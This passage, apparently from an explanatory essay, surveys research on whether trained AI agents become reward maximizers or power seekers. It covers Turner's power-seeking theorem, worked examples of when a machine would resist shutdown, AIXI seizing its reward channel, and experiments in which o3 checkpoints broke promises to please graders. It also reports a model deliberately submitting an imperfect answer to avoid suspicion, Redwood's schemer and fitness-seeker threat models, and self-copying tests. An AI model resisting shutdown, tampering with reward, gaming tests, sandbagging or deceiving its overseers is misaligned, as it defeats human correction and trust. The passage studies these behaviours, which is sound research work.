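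On average across all 24 assignments, each of the first five robots stays on 75% of the time. Even the robot that minimizes utility usually avoids the closet, because the worst outcome is also usually somewhere else.

The robot that picks at random can still be said to seek power, because it picks an outcome at random and then brings it about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. All the robots in the table can get past their owner and reach the garden. The result therefore suggests that some of the danger comes from this ability, combined with goals that could be almost anything, and that an agent isn't safe just because it doesn't maximize.

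Maximizing still affects how much an agent will sacrifice for a small gain. A maximizer might break down a door to reach a slightly better room, just as the trading agent would crash the market for an extra dollar. A satisficer would have no reason to prefer the better room. The theorem counts the goals that favor staying on and doesn't measure how much an agent would sacrifice to stay on.

Turner and Tadepalli think that better training methods will make agents more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An older learning algorithm called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing its reward could not make it seek anything farther away. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find the key in the first room and a sword beyond it. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two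 values will make it leave to get the sword.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli saw no danger in the agents of the time, because those agents couldn't learn the long series of actions needed to prevent their own shutdown. That is less reassuring now that companies use agents for long tasks. The result doesn't apply to an agent that always accepts shutdown, whatever its other goals, and it isn't worrying for an agent that wants what people want. Safety researchers would like to build either kind of agent, but they don't yet know how to do so reliably.

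### How strong the incentive is

Even an agent that would like to stay on may have good reason not to fight for it. Let $a$ be the utility it expects if it accepts shutdown, $b$ its utility if it resists successfully, and $c$ its utility if it resists and fails. If $p$ is its chance of success, a maximizer resists when

$$p\,b + (1-p)\,c > a, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

Suppose that by Friday afternoon the paperclip machine has made 900 of its daily 1,000 paperclips, and the engineers come to switch it off. If it resists and fails, they will melt down everything it has made.

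| What the machine values | If it accepts | If it resists and wins | If it resists and loses | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made by Friday evening | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | 90% |
| Paperclips made in the next year, if shutdown is permanent | 900 | 365,000 | 0 | 0.25% |
| Paperclips made in the next year, if shutdown lasts two days | 363,000 | 365,000 | 0 | 99.5% |

The first two machines differ only in how far into the future their values extend. The one that values only what happens through Friday evening would need to be almost sure of winning before it fought, while the one that values the whole year would fight even at odds of 400 to 1 against it. The amount of space a value covers can have a similar effect. A machine that values only the paperclips in one warehouse gains little from more factories once the warehouse is full, though it may still have reason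 to guard the paperclips, which is a problem for designs that cap an agent's goal. If the value covers the whole galaxy, $b$ can be so large that even a tiny chance of success is enough, as in Pascal's mugging.

How far ahead the agent looks also matters in the theorem. Turner and colleagues note that an agent with $\gamma = 0$ cares only about its next situation. Suppose the household robot must pass through the hallway to reach the kitchen, garage or garden. A robot that looks only one step ahead compares the closet with the hallway, so staying on is best for half of its possible goals instead of three quarters.

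The third machine in the table also cares about the whole year, but it gives up very little by cooperating. Making shutdowns brief and predictable could therefore reduce the incentive to resist, at least for an agent that believes what people tell it and won't come back with a different goal. People could also threaten to punish failed resistance. If a failed attempt would lead the engineers to melt down another 100,000 paperclips from other machines, the machine that faces permanent shutdown would need a 22% chance of success, instead of 0.25%, for resistance to be worthwhile. Such threats work only while people can carry them out, so they give less protection against an agent that is confident of winning.

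An agent may also have values that count against taking power. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that even if AI systems will want some power, the case for catastrophe also has to show that they will care so little about everything else that they would be willing to permanently disempower humanity. That is a fair requirement, and neither the theorems nor the table of paperclips can meet it.

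But a value that counts against taking power has to be strong enough to outweigh what the machine would gain by taking it. Suppose the machine that faces permanent shutdown has a 50% chance of resisting successfully, and that it dislikes disobeying its engineers. Resisting would gain it 181,600 paperclips on average, so it will obey only if it dislikes disobedience at least as much as losing that many paperclips. If it valued paperclips made over the next hundred years instead of one, its dislike would have to be about a hundred times as strong.

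## Whether training on reward produces a reward maximizer

Whether a machine would resist its engineers depends on what it values, but developers can't write values directly into a trained AI system. In reinforcement learning, they choose a reward instead. People often assume that training on this reward produces a reward maximizer, which would have a reason to take control of whatever supplies its reward.

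### How reward changes a system

Suppose a robot can put a piece of litter in a bin or drop it on the floor. A single number in its network, $\theta$, controls the choice, and the chance that it uses the bin is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At first $\theta$ is 0, so the chance is 50%. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, change $\theta$ after each attempt by the rule

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

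Here $a$ is the action the robot took, $\pi_\theta(a)$ is the probability of that action, $G$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The last factor gives the direction to move $\theta$ to make the action more likely. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the reward is 1 for the bin and 0 for the floor. The first time the robot uses the bin, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the chance of using it again rises to 62%. A second use raises the chance to 71%.

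In this calculation, the reward is a multiplier inside the training program. The robot doesn't have to observe the reward or know that it exists. Training has selected the robot for earning reward, but the robot may be trying to find litter or just following a habit. If the engineers switch off the training program, the reward stops, but the robot goes on using the bin.

### What a reward can express

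The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal as maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals this is true of. They treat a goal as a ranking of possible histories, and of lotteries over histories. A reward can express the goal if the ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition about time. The value of a history then has the form

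$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything after it, $r(t)$ is the reward for that step, and $\gamma(t)$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the rest counts.

The fifth condition means that the first step can't reverse the ranking of what comes after it. A dog owner who wants a different walk every day breaks this condition. If she went to the park on Monday, she prefers the river on Tuesday, and if she went to the river, she prefers the park. No reward that depends only on the current day's walk can express this. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that there are tasks that no reward of this kind can express, and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. A reward that also depends on the previous day's walk can express what the dog owner wants.

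Goals with a strict limit are harder. Suppose a courier firm wants the cheapest service that delivers at most 10% of its parcels late.

| Service | Cost per parcel | Late parcels |
|---|---|---|
| A | $8 | 5% |
| B | $5 | 15% |
| C | $9 | 1% |

The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if it sends half its parcels by C, it prefers to send the other half by B, because only 8% will then be late and this is cheaper than combining C with A. Adding C has reversed its preference between A and B, which the independence axiom forbids. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such goals can also break continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the hypothesis excludes values that a person cannot compare, which is how some people see justice and mercy.

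These results are about what a reward can express. Bowling and colleagues separately consider the case where a designer has the goal and sends rewards to another agent that learns from them. If the designer's preferences satisfy the conditions, some reward ranks the agent's possible behaviors exactly as the designer would. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent trained on this reward will adopt the designer's goal, or that it will want the reward.

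### An agent that wants reward by design

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, wants reward because its definition says so. At each step $k$ it picks the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_k + r_{k+1} + \dots + r_m \mid \text{history},\, a\,\right]$$

which is the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step $m$, assuming that it also chooses well later. To work out the average, AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count most. The result is a precise picture of what a very intelligent reward maximizer would do.

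In *Learning What to Value*, Daniel Dewey argued that the reward-maximizing agent AIXI would take over its reward channel. Suppose AIXI looks after a garden, and the owner presses a button that sends it one unit of reward each day the beds are free of weeds. Good gardening earns it 365 units a year. Taking control of the button and pressing it once a second would earn it more than 31 million. AIXI would then have no use for the garden and a strong reason to keep the owner away from the button. Dewey concluded that a very capable reward maximizer will serve human goals only while that is its best way to get reward. He proposed that designers build agents that are uncertain about the right utility function and learn about it from evidence.

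Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne made a more general version of the argument in 2022. They imagine a magic box that displays a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards either by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. It can test which explanation is right by holding a paper with "1" written on it in front of the lens. If this brings a high reward, the agent has learned that it doesn't need the box, and it can do best by permanently controlling the camera and removing anyone who might interfere.

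The argument needs several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its surroundings, and it must plan sensibly under uncertainty, including by running useful experiments. It must not start with a strong bias toward the explanation its designers had in mind, and it must lose little by experimenting. The agent must also have enough possible actions that some way of seizing the reward probably exists, and it must be able to beat people in a contest for it. Some of these assumptions could fail, since a program that can only answer multiple-choice questions, for example, can't reach the camera.

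The argument also assumes that the agent plans to get reward, whatever reward turns out to be. AIXI does this by definition. An agent that had instead come to care about the state of the world would learn from the experiment that the camera is easy to fool, and might never fool it again.

### Reinforcement learning combined with search

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, worries about systems that learn from reward and also use a model of the world to search for plans. Developers have to write the reward as code, and nobody knows how to write code about the real world that would have good results if a powerful agent ruthlessly maximized it. For example, an agent rewarded each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button could get more reward by kidnapping the supervisor's children.

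Byrnes thinks such an agent may want something other than exactly what the code describes. If it gets a reward whenever a supervisor smiles, he expects it to end up wanting smiles rather than wanting to be kind, because smiles are easier to recognize, come right before the reward, and accompany it more reliably. Wanting a mixture of things wouldn't make the agent safer. An AI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because neither cares about people.

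One of his examples is a program that a student created by simulated evolution to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. It won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed. This shows how well an automatic search can find behavior that scores highly. But the student's algorithm did the searching, and the program it produced may not have had any goal.

Humans are a difficulty for Byrnes's view, since we learn from reward and make plans, yet most of us care about others. He replies that evolution gave the human brain an unusual reward function, which nobody yet knows how to copy. He therefore calls this way of building AI terrifying but not certain to end badly. He also makes an exception for language models, whose behavior he thinks still comes mostly from imitating human writing.

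### Reward as a shaper of habits

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning usually won't produce reward maximizers. His essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, is mainly about policy-gradient methods like the one that trained the litter robot. These methods strengthen whatever in the system led to a successful action. When someone enjoys a pizza with friends, her brain may reinforce the thoughts that got her there, such as "the shop is nearby" or "my friends are fun". It can reinforce the thought "this will be rewarding" only if she had that thought. Similarly, a robot putting litter away is probably tracking litter and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to find litter and take it to a bin.

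Suppose the robot later discovers the button that delivers its reward. If it wants litter in bins, it can work out that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that more litter would then stay on the ground. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. Agents' tendency to protect their goals makes them harder to correct, but here it would discourage the robot from tampering with its reward.

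A common reply is that training keeps whatever gets the most reward, so it should eventually produce an agent that aims at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for having descendants without producing animals that aim to have them. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors a robot that aims to reach red objects as much as one that aims at reward.

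Whether training on reward produces a reward maximizer depends on how often the reward fails to match performance on the intended task. Suppose a model trains on 100 programming problems, and 5 of them have a faulty test that correct code will fail. A model that tries to write correct code passes 95, while one that tries to guess what the grader will accept could pass all 100, so training favors guessing. But training can reinforce this behavior only if the model sometimes thinks about the grader already.

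Turner's comparison with people also has limits, as he partly admits. He defines a "reward optimizer", his term for a reward maximizer, as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of a pizza without the pizza over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. He accepts that some people value reward strongly and many value it a little. He also accepts that AIXI would kill people to control its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like AIXI.

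### What Turner changed his mind about

In late 2025, Turner reviewed his argument in light of language models. He still held that systems trained with reinforcement learning aren't reward maximizers by definition, and that in practice a reward function is a tool for shaping a system, not a description of a goal. But he withdrew one argument for expecting systems not to care mainly about reward, which was that a system would learn what reward is only late in training, after it had acquired other goals. A language model is trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about reward from the start, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts.

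He also worries that models have learned the idea that smart AIs chase reward, and may chase it themselves because they see themselves as smart AIs. For these reasons he now thinks reward maximizers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one. To prove him wrong, researchers would have to publish a case of a model that, across a variety of tasks, chose a higher reward signal over finishing the task more than 70% of the time. The model would have to do this by trying to influence the signal itself, without having been told or specifically trained to maximize reward.

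This definition excludes most specification gaming. A model that writes code to return the answers a test expects exploits the test but doesn't tamper with the reward system. The boundary is not always clear, however. In one case, an AI that had to reduce a program's running time overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. The timer, like the camera in Cohen's example, could count as part of the task or as part of the reward system.

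Turner's main evidence is an older experiment on reward tampering, which means changing the mechanism that produces the reward. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it altered that code in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though its training had encouraged gaming. But none of that training involved tampering with reward, so the few cases also suggest that milder gaming can sometimes lead to tampering. And the model was much less capable than current ones.

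Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a more recent warning in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a series of lectures from November. He argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano also discussed agents that took over the computer cluster on which OpenAI was testing them. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

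Christiano and Turner agree that models game their tests, but Christiano is more willing to describe this as wanting a high score. Gaming alone can't show whether that description is right. A model might special-case a test because it wants a high score, because it thinks passing the test is the task, or because it learned the trick as a habit.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

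A model that aims at its grader's approval should behave differently when its beliefs about what the grader likes change. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, used this idea in a joint experiment, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader could be a training program, an evaluation or a monitor.

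Models often notice that they are being tested when a prompt states the grader's preference. One model in the researchers' trials chose what users preferred, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. The researchers therefore used further training to change the model's beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that described an invented fact as if it were true, then trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

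Most of the tests concerned harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in Python code, where both work equally well. Teaching the model that the grader likes single quotes isn't enough, because the model may infer that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must approve of the law and adopted the style.

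To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues made the grader disagree with someone else. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes, and another copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. The difference in behavior is the grader gap:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

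Here $f$ is the feature, in this case single quotes, and $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model's code has it. $G_f$ means the grader prefers the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the other party prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses single quotes 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that always follows the grader scores 100, one that always follows the users scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0.

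### The gap grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in its training. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to make its o3 model more capable, before any safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, to cover three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

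On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader disagreed with. When the documents described a disagreement between two of the other parties, the gap between them changed little, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to what they read about anyone's wishes. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and much less certain on some of the longer tasks. The result also comes from a single training run, and other runs could differ.

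In a second set of tests, the researchers replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without the tool. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they said the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
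|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests and that an honest answer would fail them. It made the promise, called what it was about to do "explicit deception", and used the tool. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it may not be typical. But they found a similar difference between the checkpoints in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

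The 9% result is at least as interesting as the 87% result. In the 9% condition, the late checkpoint believed that the leadership wanted the task done and the grader wanted honesty, and it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished. This comes close to choosing reward over the finished task, as Turner's definition requires. However, the model didn't try to change the reward signal, and it could have had other reasons to keep its promise. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before in both conditions.

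A simpler example leaves less room for other explanations. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even ones. The model answered 4. In related tests, the released version of o3, which had gone through safety training, followed such hints less often than the late checkpoint. It isn't clear to what extent safety training removed the tendency rather than just hiding it.

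### Checking the measure

The researchers tested the grader gap on models whose leanings they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers think their training had not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

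A stricter check used two models that another group, the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had trained by rewarding them for passing programming tests in any way they could. Both had learned to rewrite the tests. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. Since the documents never mentioned rewriting tests, the increase suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to rewrite them.

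The method still has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before it worked reliably, so a model that showed no gap might still be reward-seeking. Models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts in complicated tasks. And a more capable model might notice that someone had planted its beliefs.

Other evidence supports the basic finding that models keep track of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned a grader. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward.

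### Wanting reward or using it

A large grader gap doesn't show that a model wants reward for its own sake. Two employees might always do what their manager will praise, one because she loves praise and the other because she wants a promotion so that she can later run the company her own way. If the manager's tastes change, both will change their behavior. A model could likewise follow its grader because it values high scores, or because it has some other goal and expects that low scores would lead developers to retrain it. The experiment changes what a model believes about the grader but not why it follows the grader, so it would give the same result in both cases. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both motives.

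The two would behave differently if getting reward no longer served the further goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. A model that wants only its current reward should set it to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then decide not to use it, while a model waiting for a better opportunity should decline.

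It is hard to get the model to believe the offer. Late checkpoints of o3 reasoned at great length about what any unusual situation was meant to test. In one test, a prompt warned that people would review the model's reasoning if it exploited a hint, and the model sometimes decided that this was a bluff and exploited the hint anyway. If a model doubts what developers tell it, its choice may reflect that doubt more than its goals, even when the test is honest.

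### Reward now, or influence later

Redwood Research argues that reward on the current task is only one of several goals a trained system might come to pursue. Training preserves the patterns of behavior that do well in it, much as evolution preserves successful genes. A system might therefore pursue reward, the exact quantity that reinforces a single action, or being the system that developers end up using. Redwood calls all of these systems fitness-seekers.

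The best-known kind of reward maximizer tries to get a high reward on the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. The risk depends heavily on how much work it treats as one episode. If it gets its reward after writing one short program, it has no time to take over, but if it treats months of work at a company as a single episode, taking over could become a realistic way to secure a high reward. Such a system would probably monitor its own copies fairly honestly, because reporting a copy's misbehavior could earn it a reward and it doesn't value the copy's reward. This works only while people can recognize the reported misbehavior.

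A system could have an even narrower aim. Reinforcement learning often adjusts each action according to its return, the total of the rewards that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2\, r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and counts in full for every action, the return on each action equals the reward on the episode, so nobody could tell from a system's behavior which of the two it wants. But suppose developers also give each action an approval score that counts only toward that action. At one step, the system could tidy its notes, which would lower that step's score by 1 and raise the next step's by 2. A system that wants reward on the episode would tidy them because it gains 1 overall, while one that cares only about the return on its present action would not. Redwood thinks this selfishness could make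 a system safer, since almost no system could take over the world with one action. But Redwood has limited trust in this, because a system might still cooperate across its actions. If it eventually controlled the reward, it could give high reward to the earlier actions that had helped, at little loss to itself.

Redwood worries more about a system that wants influence after deployment. Such a system would turn down the reward in an honest test if accepting might lead developers to replace it, and would hide any behavior they might object to. Højmark and colleagues mention a case in which this motive is hard to rule out. Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It may have been protecting its score on that task or trying not to attract attention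 that could matter later.

Developers could create this more dangerous kind of system by accident. If they run honest tests, find that a model grabs the reward, and train it until it stops, the model may have learned to care less about reward. But it may instead have learned to distrust such offers, or to put staying in use ahead of reward, and it would pass the test in all three cases. Redwood expects that a company racing its rivals would be tempted to keep training until the warning signs disappeared.

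Systems that want influence in deployment resemble schemers, safety researchers' term for AIs that behave well in training so they can pursue a long-term goal later. The two differ mainly in how far ahead they look. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that most fitness-seekers, such as reward-seekers, are safer than schemers. Copies of a reward-seeker may betray one another because each wants its own reward, whereas copies of a schemer share one ambitious goal. People would also need very few resources to give a reward-seeker most of what it wants.

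Such systems could still cause a disaster. An outsider could bribe them with as little as their owners need to satisfy them. During a long deployment, one copy might adopt a more ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared notes or memory. And a system with superhuman abilities might decide that the surest way to get its reward is to take control from the people who provide it, as Dewey and Cohen expected.

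Redwood's most immediate worry, which doesn't involve a takeover, is that fitness-seekers used for research will try to do well only in ways that someone might check. This does less harm to research on making AI more capable, where an experiment usually shows whether a new method works, than to safety research, which is harder to check. A system seeking a good score for its report on a new model's safety has a reason to make the report convincing, but will look for hidden dangers only if it expects the grader to notice when it has missed one.

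## Whether language-model agents behave like maximizers

The grader-gap experiment tests only whether a language model aims to please its grader, and a model that ignores its grader might still maximize something else. Since 2025, several groups have looked for signs of maximizing in general, and their conclusions seem hard to reconcile. One group reported that large models have coherent value systems, another saw models behave like runaway optimizers, and a third described models' failures as an incoherent "hot mess".

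### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models have coherent preferences. They used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question offered two of these outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can influence the answer, the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

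They then looked for utilities that would account for these frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome $x$ varies from one answer to the next around an average $\mu_x$, with variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

The function $\Phi$ uses the normal distribution to turn $z$ into a probability. If $x$ has an average utility of 1 and $y$ has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. The test is whether utilities fitted to some of a model's choices also predict the others.

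Results improved with model size. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

So large models' answers, at least, can be described as maximizing a function, and unlike Dewey's function, this one predicts new answers. That doesn't mean the models search for ways to get what they prefer, since answering "A" doesn't bring anything about. One of the experiments used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named their top-rated option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over to a different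 kind of question, though naming a painting is still a statement rather than an action.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this if asked directly. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, as expected of a maximizer that protects its goals. However, they were also more averse to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force. Mazeika and colleagues add that none of this shows that current models actively resist changes to their values.

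### Effects of wording

A common criticism is that a model's preferences depend on how someone asks about them. Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and averaging the results can hide this. A model that always picks the outcome listed first will choose each one half the time, so the method will treat it as indifferent between them.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The models' preferences almost never formed circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the models avoided investments that were worse in both respects. All twelve were averse to risk, though some much more than others. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how a model valued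 it, and adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

A maximizer with a fixed utility function over investments would ignore both changes. The changes mostly affected how strong a model's preferences were, not how it ranked the options, so they altered its choice only when it was close to indifferent. A trader who exploited these shifts would do limited damage, because they would mostly be trading things the model valued about equally. The criticism is right that these preferences aren't fixed, but that doesn't make them meaningless. Buchanan and Foster also had the models answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so their results are about snap judgments.

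### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models will work for what they want, as people usually do. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, which confirms that the basic finding of Mazeika and colleagues holds for newer models.

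They then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation from Chinese, and presented it as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of a certain nationality from a terminal illness. The promised outcome was either one the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low, depending on the version of the prompt. Three other language models judged which entry was better without being shown the promised outcome. The researchers used the same method to test other changes to the prompt.

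| First version of the prompt | Second version | How often the first version's entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Winning funds an outcome the model ranked high | Winning funds an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to perform well | Doesn't urge it | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Winning funds something harmful | Mentions no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and the models did no better when the gap between the two outcomes was larger. An agent that always did its best would also show no difference, but these models can't have been doing their best, because they wrote better when the prompt urged them to.

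The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. But they took the story into account, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful things, so that response may be a trained habit and only weak evidence of what models want.

This experiment is relevant to whether models look for ways to get what they prefer, because writing a better essay was one way to get it. The seven models apparently didn't do this. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the strongest models available, and a model could still pursue its preferences in another setting.

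### Using every ability for a task

Most agents work toward goals that users give them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for such a goal. A model that builds a poor tower may be bad at building towers or may not be trying very hard. To separate the two, they compared each model with the best it could have done given its own skills:

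$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]$ is the model's average score, $\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the average score of random actions, and the maximum is over all ways of acting that need no more skill than the model has. Suppose towers built by random actions average 15 centimeters and the model's skills would let it average 17. If it averages 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5. A model with weak skills can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of them.

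In one task, each model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%, or about 1 centimeter for a 10-centimeter block. Averaging four measurements halves the error. The researchers first tested how accurately a model could find a block's height when that was its only job.

All eight models took fewer measurements when they also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat, but the score was still lower than its abilities allowed.

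An agent whose only goal was to build the tallest tower would have kept measuring as long as another measurement might change its choice. These models stopped sooner, perhaps because they had other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers often train models to be brief and finish promptly, and a model with such a goal has a reason to stop measuring. The tests date from March and April 2025 and excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. Developers have since built agents that carry out much longer tasks, so the low scores are a poor guide to current systems.

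*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tries to separate an agent's aims from its skill, and examines the agent's internal activity for information about its goal. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to reach an intermediate goal first, as one would expect of a system that searches. But features that looked like a goal and were irrelevant to the task also affected its behavior.

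### Intermediate goals nobody asked for

According to the argument about instrumental goals, an agent that searches hard for one thing may start to pursue others that would help it get that thing. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for this behavior. In one case, a model that had to make money tried to copy itself. The researchers expected such behavior to be more common in models like OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, than in models trained mainly on human feedback, and their results consistently supported this.

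A reading group that discussed the paper in May 2025 found the design less convincing than the results. The paper compared finished products that could differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. The only clearly fair comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3. Some prompts also seemed to hint at an unconventional solution, so a model that copied itself may have done so because of the hint.

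The second problem is more serious for the question of maximizing. If a model copies itself after the prompt suggests copying, this shows only that it follows suggestions. Better evidence that it searches for ways to make money would be if it thought of copying itself without prompting and gave that up when it stopped making money. The main result is still plausible, since it agrees with the experiments in which reinforcement learning made specification gaming more common.

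### A model that couldn't stop

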